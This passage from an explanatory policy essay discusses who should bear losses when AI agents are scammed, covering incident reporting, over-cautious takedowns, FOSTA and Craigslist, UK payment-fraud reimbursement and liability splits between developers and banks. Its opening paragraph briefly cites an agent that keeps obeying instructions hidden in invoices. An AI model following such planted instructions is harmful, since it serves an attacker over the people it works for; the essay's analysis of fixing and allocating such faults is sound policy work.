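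Information is the easiest thing for a receiver to send a developer. If fifty banks report that the same agent keeps obeying instructions hidden in invoices, the developer can fix the fault once for everybody. Banks have no general duty to make such reports. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but those reports go to the state. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but those rules do not apply yet and do not cover a bank that merely receives a payment.

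### What cautious receivers cost other people

A receiver can often reduce its own liability by refusing more people, as happens in notice systems. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of more than 100 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google. About one in 25 sampled requests targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. These figures describe the requests, so they do not measure how much lawful material was removed.

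In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how hosts respond to unfounded copyright complaints. It posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, then complained that the text infringed copyright. The copyright had expired long before, but seven providers removed the text. The sample was tiny and the test is old, but it shows how little some providers checked before deleting a customer's page.

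A liable firm may also withdraw a whole service. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of section 230's protection for claims about sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Within days of the Senate's vote, and before the president had signed the bill, Craigslist closed its American personal ads to everyone, including people looking for a date. The company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services.

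FOSTA's early benefits were hard to find. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once by that March. It also found that some of the remaining sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. The authorities had shut down Backpage, the largest site of this kind, just before FOSTA became law, so the effects of the two events are difficult to separate.

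Banks may similarly drop their riskier customers. Some people told Frontier Economics they feared this would happen under the UK scheme. So far the evidence shows more obstacles to payments, mainly for riskier ones such as cryptocurrency and international transfers, and for customers banks consider vulnerable or suspect of being money mules. The UK payments regulator had predicted that delays and obstacles would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not measure that cost, and nobody has counted the honest customers banks turned away.

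The cost to the payment firms is clearer. Frontier Economics estimates that they spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rules. Total refunds stayed about the same, but the burden shifted between firms. For most firms with usable figures, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, including one of 2.6% of revenue. Smaller and growing firms may find such costs harder to absorb, though there was no clear evidence in the first year that the scheme had driven firms out of the market or discouraged new ones.

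### Ways to limit the damage

A cap protects a firm from a single ruinous claim. The UK's limit of £85,000 still covers more than 95% of the value of reimbursable scams over Faster Payments, so banks have nearly as much reason to prevent them as they would without it. But the limit applies to each claim separately, so a small firm that received a hundred large scam payments could still owe £4.25 million as its half of the reimbursements.

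Firms also need to be able to look for harm without creating new liability. Section 230 and Australia's scam law already protect some good-faith efforts, and a similar rule could encourage AI developers to search their agents' records for fraud and warn the banks involved. The rule should not protect a developer that keeps finding the same fault and does nothing, because developers could then use searches to avoid responsibility.

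Appeals help people whom a receiver has wrongly refused, as long as the answer comes quickly. Zhang and Xu would also require platforms to log their reasons for refusing a certified agent, and the developer could use those reasons to see what to fix. But an appeal can only reverse a decision about a particular person, so it could not have helped the people who lost Craigslist's personal advertisements, which closed for everyone.

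The most ambitious reply is to scale each firm's liability to its control, so that it pays for what it could have prevented. In the two-route model, suppose the developer bears 60% of the losses on both routes and the bank bears the other 40% on the route it checks. The safeguard then saves the developer £36,000, more than its £30,000 cost. With the safeguard in place, the check saves the bank £16,000, just above its £15,000 cost, so both firms act. At an equal split, the developer would only break even on the safeguard. If the bank bore all the losses on its own route and the victims bore all the losses on the other, the developer would not add the safeguard.

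Real courts do not have these numbers. IMDA's working group thought it could be very hard to prove which company in the chain had caused an AI agent's error, let alone to divide the blame, and some members doubted that a claimant could pinpoint the cause at all. But Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. She thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share.

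IMDA describes one method, similar to Lichtman and Posner's proposal, in which a single party compensates the victim first and then recovers money from the others at fault. If the bank paid first, it could recover money only with access to the agent's logs, which the developer or deployer usually holds.
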